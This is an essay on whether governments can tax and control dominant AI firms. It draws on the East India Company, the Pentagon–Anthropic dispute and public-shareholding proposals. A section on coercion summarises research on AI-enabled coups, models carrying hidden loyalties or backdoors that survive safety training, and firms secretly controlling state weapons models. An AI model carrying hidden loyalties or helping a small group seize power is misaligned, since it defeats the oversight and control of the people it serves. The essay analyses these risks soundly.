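A government may support an industry without being paid to, because it wants the jobs, the exports or an advantage over a rival country. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position because officials need companies to invest, so they consider what companies want even without lobbying.

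In November 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration would name more than two dozen American companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as AI "national champions". Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* lists faster export licenses, help abroad and access to federal financing among the possible benefits. The plan goes back to the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. CBS News' *White House unveils U.S. strategic plan on AI* describes the Action Plan's export packages and its proposal to withhold federal funding from states with "burdensome" AI rules.

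On November 16, the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies whose products American diplomats will offer to foreign buyers (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term. Nineteen companies lead the groups, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, which adds that selection is not a contract. Later that month, the department announced an agreement with Qatar to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*).

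The official terms are more limited than the phrase "national champions" suggests. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) says selected groups may get priority for license reviews and financing referrals, but it guarantees neither a license nor financing. The notice uses "National Champion Enterprises" only for foreign companies that join an American group to sell in their own country.

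The government also does not give the industry everything it wants. On the day it named the 33 groups, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on AI chip exports. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports new limits on sales to outside data centers in countries under American arms embargoes, and license requirements for five more countries. Security officials evidently still have influence when their aims conflict with the exporters'.

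A dividend state would have a stronger reason to promote its AI firms than the United States has now. At a 49% tax rate, it would receive 49 cents of every extra dollar of rent they earned abroad. A minimal state is not supposed to promote anyone's exports, but voters who lived on the dividend might want it to. (State-owned shares would create a similar conflict of interest.)

The same voters might want to protect a monopoly. Suppose more competition would lower prices enough to reduce the firm's rent by $500 billion. Citizens would lose $245 billion in dividends, or about $720 each. If they were the firm's only customers, they would save the full $500 billion and be much better off. But if 70% of the firm's sales were abroad, they would save only $150 billion, or about $440 each, and would be better off with the monopoly. Citizens profit from the monopoly whenever the tax rate is higher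 than the share of sales made at home, leaving aside what they would gain by using more AI at the lower price. A majority of voters would then want to keep competitors out, so the firm would not have to bribe anyone to do it.

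## Who can use force against whom

Even if a rent tax survives lobbying, the state still has to collect it from firms that might refuse to pay. The bargaining model represented this problem with π, the chance that the state can enforce its demand. For a land tax, π is close to one because a sheriff can sell the land, but if a firm has its own means of coercion, π depends on whether the state or the firm would win a conflict.

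### When the strongest protector is a firm

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* starts from a world without a state, where people pay private agencies to protect their rights. Eventually the clients of two agencies quarrel, and the agencies disagree about who is right. If the agencies fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins near its own base, clients move or switch until each agency has its own territory. If they are evenly matched, they agree to obey a common court rather than keep fighting. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system of enforcement. Nozick thought protection tends toward monopoly more than other trades do, because the second-strongest agency can't protect its clients against the strongest.

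A few people still prefer to enforce their own rights. The dominant agency forbids them to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable. It owes them compensation for this ban, and the cheapest way to provide it is to protect them too. The agency now has a monopoly on force and protects everyone in its territory, so it has become a minimal state. Nozick claimed that it violated nobody's rights in becoming one. Rothbard objected that no real state has ever begun this way.

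The protection agencies in Nozick's story are businesses, so the dominant one could be an AI firm. People would leave the old government for the firm, just as they left the weaker agencies, and the firm would owe protection to those who didn't switch. It would not owe anyone a dividend, since Nozick's agency sells protection and compensates only people it prevents from enforcing their own rights. If the old government sent a tax bill, the firm could declare the government's method of measuring rent unreliable and forbid collection, and nobody would be strong enough to overrule it.

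A minimal-state dividend program therefore assumes that the state has a monopoly on force, which is in doubt here. Nozick's theory explains how the strongest protector becomes a state, but not what a state can do once it is no longer the strongest.

### The East India Company

Britain spent about ninety years trying to collect money from, and then control, the English East India Company, which had its own army. Elizabeth I chartered the company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters let it raise troops, coin money and make war. Its forces defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and neighboring provinces. By the early nineteenth century it had well over 150,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

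The political scientists Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman call such businesses "company-states" in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020). European rulers wanted trade in places their own officials and fleets could barely reach, so they lent sovereign powers to merchants who would bear the cost. Phillips and Sharman argue that the arrangement failed as wars used up the profits and governments became more able and willing to rule directly.

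Robert Clive, the company's commander in Bengal, expected the province to yield a surplus of about £1.65 million a year. The Earl of Chatham, then prime minister, thought that revenue from conquered land belonged to the Crown, while the company considered it private property. The two sides left the question open and agreed that the company would pay the Treasury £400,000 a year from 1767, about a quarter of Clive's estimate. Parliament also capped the dividend at 10%, after shareholders had voted themselves 12.5%.

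The arrangement resembled a rent tax, because the company had taken this income by conquest rather than producing it. The arrangement collapsed within about five years. Military costs rose, and a famine in 1769–70 killed at least a million people in Bengal, and by some estimates ten million. The company also had large stocks of unsold tea. When a banking panic began in London in June 1772, the Bank of England would not lend the company enough to pay its bills. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and waived the yearly £400,000 until the company repaid the loan. The Treasury had received at most about £2 million under the deal, so the loan equaled at least 70% of what it had collected.

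Parliament gained control over the company in return for the loan. It limited the dividend to 6% until the company repaid the money. The Regulating Act of 1773 named a governor-general and four councillors to run Bengal, provided for a royal court in Calcutta, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India.

The East India Company could still resist government control through politics. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill to put commissioners chosen by Parliament in charge of the company. The company campaigned against it, King George III pressed the House of Lords to reject it, and the government fell. A milder law in 1784 set up a government board to supervise the company's political and military business.

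Parliament renewed the East India Company's charter for twenty years at a time and changed the terms each time. In 1793 the company promised the Treasury £500,000 a year, but it paid very little of this because it had wars to fund. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833, leaving it to govern India. In 1857 much of the company's Bengal army rebelled, and Parliament ended company rule the following year. About 10,000 of the company's European soldiers left the service after the Crown refused them a bounty for transferring, but they did not fight to keep the company in power.

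The East India Company never turned its army on Parliament. Its soldiers were months away by ship, while its directors, most of its shareholders and its tea auctions were in London.

| Parliament's hold | How it worked | Counterpart for an AI firm |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The company's privileges expired unless Parliament renewed them | Weak: corporations don't expire, though licenses and contracts do |
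| Credit | The company needed a public loan in 1773 | Partial: firms need outside money during a build-out, mostly from private investors |
| Navy | Warships protected the company's trade from France | Partial: states protect cables, chip supplies and data centers, but also buy cyber defense from the firms |
| People at home | Directors and shareholders lived under British law | Strong in the home state |

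An AI firm's need for outside money is the hold over it most likely to disappear. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report. A firm that needs that much from investors has a strong reason not to frighten them by defying a tax office. But the firm in the bargaining model earns $1 trillion of rent a year, so it could pay for its own expansion.

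The comparison is also more encouraging for a firm's home state than for a state that hosts it. The ruler of Bengal had none of Parliament's leverage over the company, and his successors lived on an allowance the company paid them.

### What the state can do now

The US government can put pressure on an AI firm without physical force by refusing an export license or charging for one. Under a January 2026 rule on advanced chips, companies selling to China must give the government part of the proceeds, which Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* puts at roughly 15–20%. The government doesn't have to measure a company's economic rent to collect this money, because a company that doesn't pay can't make the sale.

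Presidents can also apply informal pressure. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive in August 2025 and announced days later that the government would take a 10% stake in the company. It also describes the White House's "instrumental role" in getting Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang as its chief executive.

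Under ordinary tax law, the Internal Revenue Service can seize a company's bank accounts and property without suing first, once the tax debt is final. Police can also arrest executives. In August 2024, French authorities arrested Pavel Durov, whose messaging service Telegram had more than 900 million users. The following month, Telegram said it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of suspects in response to valid legal requests.

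A data center would be physically easy to seize, because it is a large building that needs constant power. The law is a bigger obstacle. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he gave them back. A tax passed by Congress, with seizure as the penalty for nonpayment, would have a much firmer legal basis.

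### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used several of its powers against a single AI developer, Anthropic. This account relies mainly on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years to supply AI to the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models, but Anthropic refused to drop these two restrictions.

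On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on directing industry for national defense, to make it supply the models without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

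Anthropic still refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even on unrelated work. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within a week.

Hegseth made the designation formal in early March under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The statute in her case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The statute also gave Hegseth no power to make contractors shun the company, though the Pentagon remained free to choose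 another supplier.

The second statute is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, holding that Anthropic could meet this definition by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor for enforcing restrictions the government disliked. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work but does not ban it across the federal government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes.

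Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the Washington case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the existing ruling lets any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

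The government showed that it could cut a major AI firm out of federal work within days. But it did not get the unrestricted models it had demanded, and investors still bought the company's shares. The courts made the government defend its actions, though it won in Washington.

Collecting a tax would be easier in one respect, because a tax office can take money from a bank account without the help of the firm's engineers, whereas the Pentagon wanted a service that only Anthropic could supply. A general tax passed by Congress would also avoid most of Judge Lin's objections, since it wouldn't single out a critic.

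### Cyber capabilities that firms release selectively

While the government was fighting Anthropic in court, it was also seeking its help. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo emailed its chief executive that they were "very close" to a contract. On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials before making Mythos available outside the company and later gave government partners access. News reports at around that time said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos.

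Anthropic knew what its Mythos model could do before the government did, and decided who could use it. That gives the firm power even if it never attacks anyone. A model that finds software flaws can help a tax office fix its software or help an intruder break in. If a firm withheld its best model from the tax office, the office would be exposed to anyone else who had an equally good one.

The government's lawyers raised a related worry, arguing that Anthropic might introduce new "red lines" later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for a think tank that supports the administration, likewise objects to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

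In this case, the supplier had limited control. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model the Pentagon had already installed. Its influence came from how it trained each model and from the government's need for the next one. Hegseth also told the company he had many other vendors. Competition protects the government from any one supplier, but the government would still depend on the industry, and it would lose that protection if one firm got far ahead of the others.

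The US already depends on one company for much of its access to space. In June 2025, after a public quarrel with Elon Musk, Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk said SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most too important to cancel.

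### Whether force will still need many people

The East India Company's directors needed soldiers, many of whom rebelled in 1857. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check on power. Anyone who seizes a state today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a small group controlling those systems might need almost nobody else.

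The group could get this control in several ways. A head of state could have military AI systems built to obey him personally, even when his orders were illegal. An employee of an AI developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that armies and ministries later adopted, and the model could pass the loyalty on while helping to train its successors. The leaders of an AI project could keep its strongest systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

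Some experimental evidence supports the idea of a hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. However, the researchers had created it deliberately, and inserting flaws into code is far simpler than helping to overthrow a government.

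Armies still consist mostly of people. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, and a firm would need robots or autonomous weapons to replace them. Davidson and colleagues argue, however, that a coup needn't defeat a whole army, because small forces have succeeded by taking key sites and making resistance look hopeless. This argument applies better to a president or a general than to a firm. Soldiers often stand aside during a coup because the person giving orders has some claim to authority, which a chief executive would lack.

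The danger to a tax collector therefore depends on how far the state automates its own forces and who supplies the systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and buying military AI from more than one developer. The first recommendation could conflict with the Washington ruling, under which refusals trained into a supplier's AI can be grounds for excluding that supplier. Such refusals could stop a president from misusing the army, but they also give the supplier some say over what the army can do.

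### Open defiance and quiet dependence

A firm could resist a tax by openly refusing to pay and daring the state to enforce it, or by becoming so necessary that the government never demands much. For now, the evidence strongly favors the second route. The East India Company commanded an army but fought Parliament with lobbying and appeals for loans. Anthropic went to court and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. An openly defiant firm would also put its business at risk, since it relies on courts to enforce its contracts and on banks to receive its customers' payments.

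A country's dependence on a firm can protect the firm even when the state is certain to win. Suppose the firm in the bargaining model runs half the production of a $30 trillion economy, so that each day without its systems would cost the country about $41 billion. If seizing the firm's property interrupted service for twelve days, the country would lose about $493 billion in output, slightly more than the $490 billion the state could collect in a year at a 49% rate. The firm would lose only about $33 billion of rent.

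A patient government might still enforce the tax, because one victory could secure the revenue for many years. A government facing an election next month would be more likely to accept a lower rate. The firm wouldn't have to threaten anyone, since officials could work out for themselves what they could lose by enforcing the tax.

Open defiance would become more plausible if a firm could defend its data centers without human guards, or if the state's weapons ran on models that the firm secretly controlled. No known AI firm is in either position. The state would probably come to depend on a firm's systems for its defense before the firm openly defied it. That dependence would make defiance easier, because the state would have fewer ways to act against the firm.

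## Making the payments last: promises, taxes and public shareholding

A government that can make an AI firm pay this year may not be able to do so next year. If the country depends more on the firm each year, the government's bargaining position weakens each time the tax comes due. Meanwhile, citizens who have lost their jobs need the money more. Anyone making a deal with the firms today has to consider what would keep them paying in twenty years.

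### Why elites gave votes instead of money

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson studied a similar problem in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They asked why the rich men who ran European parliaments in the nineteenth century gave votes to poorer men who might then tax them. They think the rich feared revolution. Britain, for example, gave more men the vote in 1832, after riots at home and revolutions elsewhere in Europe.

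The rich could have offered money instead, but they would have had no reason to keep paying once the crowds went home. The poor knew this, so the offer would not have satisfied them. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because both sides know that one of them will later have both the power and a reason to break it. Giving the poor the vote helped to solve the problem because they still had it after the riots ended.

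Suppose a successful revolt would leave each citizen $500 a year better off, after subtracting the damage. The elite offers $1,440 a year to prevent one, but everyone expects it to pay only in years when a revolt is possible. If that is one year in ten, the offer is worth $144 a year on average, and the citizens should revolt while they can. If it is one year in two, the offer is worth $720, and they should accept. Citizens are therefore more likely to win lasting institutions when the threat of revolt is rare than when it is constant. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist party, gave workers social insurance in the 1880s but no real control of the government until 1918.

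People can lose even the vote. Black men in the American South gained it after the Civil War, while federal troops occupied the region. The troops stopped protecting them in 1877, and by the early 1900s Southern states had taken the vote from most of them through poll taxes, literacy tests and violence. Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008) that an elite that loses formal power has a reason to spend more on lobbying, bribery or force to get its way.

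### When a strike costs the owners little

Workers' main threat has been to stop working. In a $30 trillion economy where workers produce 60% of output, a general strike costs about $1.5 trillion a month. One month of striking therefore costs about three times the $490 billion that the state could collect from the firm in a year in the bargaining model, so the owners would rather pay. If workers produce only 5% of output, a strike costs $125 billion a month and would have to last nearly four months to cost as much as a year of payments to the state.

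The threat of a strike may fade permanently, unlike the threat of revolt in Acemoglu and Robinson's account, which can return after it fades. Workers therefore have a reason to settle early, and owners have a reason to delay.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend this worry beyond strikes in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people fairly well partly because they need people to work, spend, pay taxes and fight. AI could remove that need in all these areas at once without any AI system seizing power, since firms and governments that replaced people would outcompete those that didn't. The losses could reinforce each other, as in Zingales's vicious circle, if AI companies used their profits to get laws that made it easier to replace more people. Citizens might keep their votes while elections decided less and less.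 This argument is about incentives, and there is little evidence yet about how quickly they would work.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suggest that such fears may be too fatalistic. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any work a person can.) They point out that almost every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labor the market values little, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Taxpayers keep these payments going by funding a legal system that punishes any of them who cheat.

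American Social Security supports their case. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to their future benefits, yet Congress has kept paying them. But most people who pay for Social Security expect to collect it one day, and retired people vote in large numbers. The owners of AI firms would never need the dividend. Aid to poor families may be a closer comparison, since most taxpayers don't expect to claim it. In 1996, Congress replaced its open-ended funding for this aid with a fixed grant of about $16.5 billion a year, and inflation has since cut its value by about half.

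Mutual punishment also works better among millions of taxpayers than among three firms. If one firm paid most of the tax, no other large taxpayer would be left to help enforce it. But citizens could still vote, and they would probably care more about the dividend than about any other policy. I think this makes Trammell and Ho's outcome possible, though pensions are weak evidence that it is likely.

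### What a firm would have to do to stop paying

Trammell and Ho rank schemes for sharing the gains from AI by how much control citizens get over the capital that funds their payments. We can also compare the schemes by what a firm would have to do to escape each one.

A voluntary promise is the easiest arrangement for a firm to escape. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues proposed that AI firms sign a binding agreement to give away part of any extremely large future profit, such as profit above 1% of world output. A firm might sign because it thinks such a profit is unlikely and wants the goodwill now. World output is roughly $115 trillion a year, which puts that threshold at about $1.15 trillion, so the firm in the bargaining model could earn its full $1 trillion of rent and owe nothing. A more profitable firm could earn some of its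 profit through a company that never signed, or persuade the beneficiaries to accept new terms.

OpenAI has already replaced a promise like this. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved anything above that for its nonprofit parent. Six years later, in October 2025, it dropped the cap and the nonprofit received about 26% of the company instead. The nonprofit may well end up richer as a result.

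A yearly tax has the force of law, but every year the firm gets a new chance to lobby, hide its income or threaten to leave. Selling permits would instead make the firm pay before it could build. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a proposal of this kind, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which governments would cap the production of robots and AI chips, auction permits to build them, and pay out the money as a "Citizen's Dividend". The revenue would shrink once firms stopped expanding, though, unless the permits expired.

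Shares are harder to escape because a company must pay the same dividend on every share of the same class, so it can't stop paying dividends to the public without also stopping them for its founders. Trammell and Ho add that a state fund would receive its dividends wherever the firm moved. But the firm can reinvest its profits and pay no dividends, and a later government can sell the fund's shares.

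Citizens could own the shares directly, which would make them harder for a government to take back. But people who need money will sell them. In 1992, the Russian government began giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small number of insiders and financiers ended up with much of the industry. Growiec and colleagues therefore want holdings that nobody can sell or accumulate. This would prevent what happened in Russia, but a share that its owner can't sell depends on the law that created it, which makes it more like a pension than ordinary property.

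| Arrangement | How a firm could stop or reduce the payments | Main obstacle for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Earn the profit in a company that never signed, or renegotiate | Someone able to sue |
| Yearly tax | Lobby, hide income, leave or refuse | The tax office and the legislature |
| Building permits | Stop expanding | State control of sites and chips |
| State fund with shares | Withhold dividends, move value elsewhere, or get the state to sell | Company law and the fund's votes |
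| Citizens' own shares | Withhold dividends, move value elsewhere, or buy the shares | Property law and any ban on selling |

Trammell and Ho also describe an extreme option, in which each citizen owns some machinery and can switch it off, which would restore something like the power to strike. They acknowledge that putting such switches on critical infrastructure would be dangerous, and use the idea mainly to show what full control would mean.

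### How a dividend can shrink without a cut

In the model used by Growiec and colleagues, production needs physical capital, such as chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can do. Once AI can do all the necessary thinking, thinking becomes abundant and physical capital limits production. The share of income that goes to physical capital then approaches 100%, while the shares that go to human work and AI software approach zero. A token tax could reduce inequality at first, but it would eventually raise very little relative to the size of the economy.

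Taxing capital and paying out the revenue would keep working, and so would giving everyone capital. If capital income were taxed at 100% and the revenue shared equally, people would receive the same incomes as if they owned equal shares of all the capital. But under the tax, a few people would still own the machines. Growiec and colleagues predict that these owners would try to evade the tax or move their capital abroad, and lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than capital income. They label this as speculation.

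This is plausible because the owners could keep a growing share of capital income without ever asking for a cut in the payment. Suppose capital income is $50,000 per person and the state pays out $12,000 of it, or 24%. If capital income grows by 10% a year and the payment rises by 3% a year to keep up with prices, after twenty years the payment will be about $21,700 out of $336,000, or 6%. If the state had indexed the payment to capital income instead, each person would receive about $80,700.

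From the early 1980s, the British government similarly raised its basic state pension in line with prices instead of earnings, and by 2010 it had fallen from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth. Pensioners' purchasing power never fell. Later governments restored the link to earnings, which suggests that a large group of voters can eventually reverse this kind of loss.

Shares don't need an indexing rule, because their value rises with the company's. Growiec and colleagues see this as their main advantage. However, they assume in their model that each input earns roughly what it contributes, and they leave monopoly power unspecified. A firm with the only good AI model could keep charging a high price for it, however abundant thinking became in principle. Software's share of income would then not vanish, nor would the revenue from taxing it.

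### OpenAI's fund, the 5% stake and the Sanders bill

OpenAI proposed its Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. According to the political economist Andy Hall's Free Systems essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and AI companies would provide some of the initial money. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", so the company has not committed to paying anything.

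OpenAI later made a more specific offer. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported in July that the company was in early talks about public ownership. Mint reports that Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies give similar stakes to a government-run fund. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, and a fund that paid out 5% of that each year would give every American about $9. By early December, no one had announced a deal.

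On June 18, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax in new shares, leaving a public fund with 50% of the company. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100.

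*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. That is consistent with paying out 5% of the fund annually, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

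But the bill does not guarantee this payment. It authorizes Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care, education and housing. Although the public would own the shares permanently, each new Congress would decide whether to pay a dividend and how to divide the money.

The fund might also lack the cash for these payouts. Under the bill, they can't require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from company dividends. Since private shareholders own the other half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Large technology companies have usually paid dividends of less than 1% of their value, and young AI companies usually pay none. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 a person. It could choose to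 sell shares, or use its votes to demand larger dividends, though larger dividends would leave the companies with less to invest.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill in June as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. President Trump could also veto it.

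### Keeping the value in the shares

A company can dilute a shareholder's stake, or shrink it, by issuing new shares. Suppose the state owns 5 of the 100 shares in a company worth $1 trillion, so its stake is worth $50 billion. If the company gives its founders 25 new shares, the state owns 5 of 125, worth $40 billion. If the company instead sold the new shares at a fair price, the money it received would prevent this loss, but the state would still have a smaller share of the votes.

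The Sanders bill prevents dilution by making the company give the fund one new share for every share it issues to anyone else, including employees. This would make it expensive to raise money. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it publicly owned, and wants to raise $10 billion from new investors. It has to give them shares worth $10 billion and give the fund the same number of shares for free. If the investment adds $10 billion to the company's value, the fund gains $5 billion and the existing private owners lose $5 billion. Those owners would agree only if they expected the investment to be worth at least twice its cost.

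Norway's oil tax avoids this problem because the state bears its share of each investment. The Sanders fund would take half the proceeds and contribute nothing. A company could borrow instead, since the bill taxes only shares. But lenders get paid before shareholders, so borrowing would make the public's stake riskier.

The owners could also move profit to another company they own, which economists call tunneling. Suppose an AI company earns a profit of $100 billion, half of which belongs to the fund. If it sells computing for $30 billion less than the market price to a company its founders own, its profit falls to $70 billion and the fund's half falls from $50 billion to $35 billion. The private owners also lose $15 billion on their shares in the AI company, but the founders gain $30 billion through the other company.

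The bill would require AI companies to split from all other businesses within 90 days, so that a conglomerate couldn't hide AI profits in another division. But the same people could still own both an AI company and a drug company that bought its services cheaply. The bill would help auditors by making large buyers of AI report their purchases, but the fund would still need the same scarce specialists as a tax office to tell whether a price was too low.

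Many technology founders keep control through special shares with extra votes. Under the bill, the fund would receive half of every class of shares, including these, and therefore half the votes, enough to block a decision but not to force one. A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint the commission's members from lists supplied by congressional leaders.

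Those representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit. They would not be required to increase the citizen dividend. American Action Forum also warns that having representatives with identical goals at every AI company might lead rivals to coordinate. The bill forbids such coordination, but it would be hard to prove.

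Non-voting shares may suit a minimal state because they keep officials out of management, but they also let the private owners alone decide whether to pay a dividend and how much to charge their other companies. The state can safely give up its vote only if it trusts the owners or has some other way to protect its money.

### What Washington got from Intel

The US government accepted a passive role of this kind when it paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or special right to information, and would vote with the company's board on most matters. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) reports that $5.7 billion of the price came from grants the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. The government therefore exchanged a subsidy for shares, which a minimal state could not do because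 it would have no subsidies to offer.

The Intel stake has been a good investment so far. It rose to as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion, according to figures in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Selling it at the lower price would bring in about $120 for each American. But Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so for now the government can get cash from the stake only by selling it. The "golden share" in U.S. Steel that the government obtained in 2025 lets it veto some company decisions but gives it no share of the profits.

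Intel was the largest of many such deals. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* reports that the government has announced or acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term. Of these deals, 22 were still only announcements and 15 had closed. The administration has pursued these deals without asking Congress. A defense bill in the Senate would give the Pentagon explicit authority through 2037 to buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries.

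In late November, Trump said he had considered a federal stake in Nvidia, and on December 1 White House officials told Semafor to take the idea seriously. He had not raised it with the company, and he worried that it might expose the government to insider-trading claims. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia doesn't need the government's help, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). His objection makes sense if public shareholding is a form of aid, but a dividend state would want shares in the companies that needed help least.

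A state that owns shares also profits from the companies it regulates. The US government decides where Nvidia may sell its best chips, so if it owned Nvidia shares, it would lose money whenever it refused an export license. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compared this to a referee with a stake in the teams, CBS News reports. He expects the new Democratic Congress to investigate the government's holdings.

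A rent tax creates a similar conflict, but shares make it more immediate. If a new safety rule reduced the value of the Sanders fund by 10%, the yearly payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $103 a person. The fall would begin as soon as investors reacted, perhaps years before the rule affected profits. Politicians would hear about the smaller checks before anyone could tell whether the rule had made people safer.

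AI firms may see this conflict as a benefit. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. OpenAI would gain from giving up a 5% stake if the government's goodwill were worth more than $62.5 billion to it. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund to rescue AI companies. A future Congress could repeal that ban, and would be under pressure to do so if the companies' failure would end the dividend.

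### A settlement written by the firms

Hall thinks the AI companies' offers will not last, whatever form they take. In his essay for Free Systems, he argues that powerful people rarely design a lasting social contract for a public that has not organized to demand one. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers drew up the New Deal under pressure from strikes and from populists such as Huey Long. Hall compares the companies' proposals to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not begun. Citizens may reject the offer, or accept it and ask for more.

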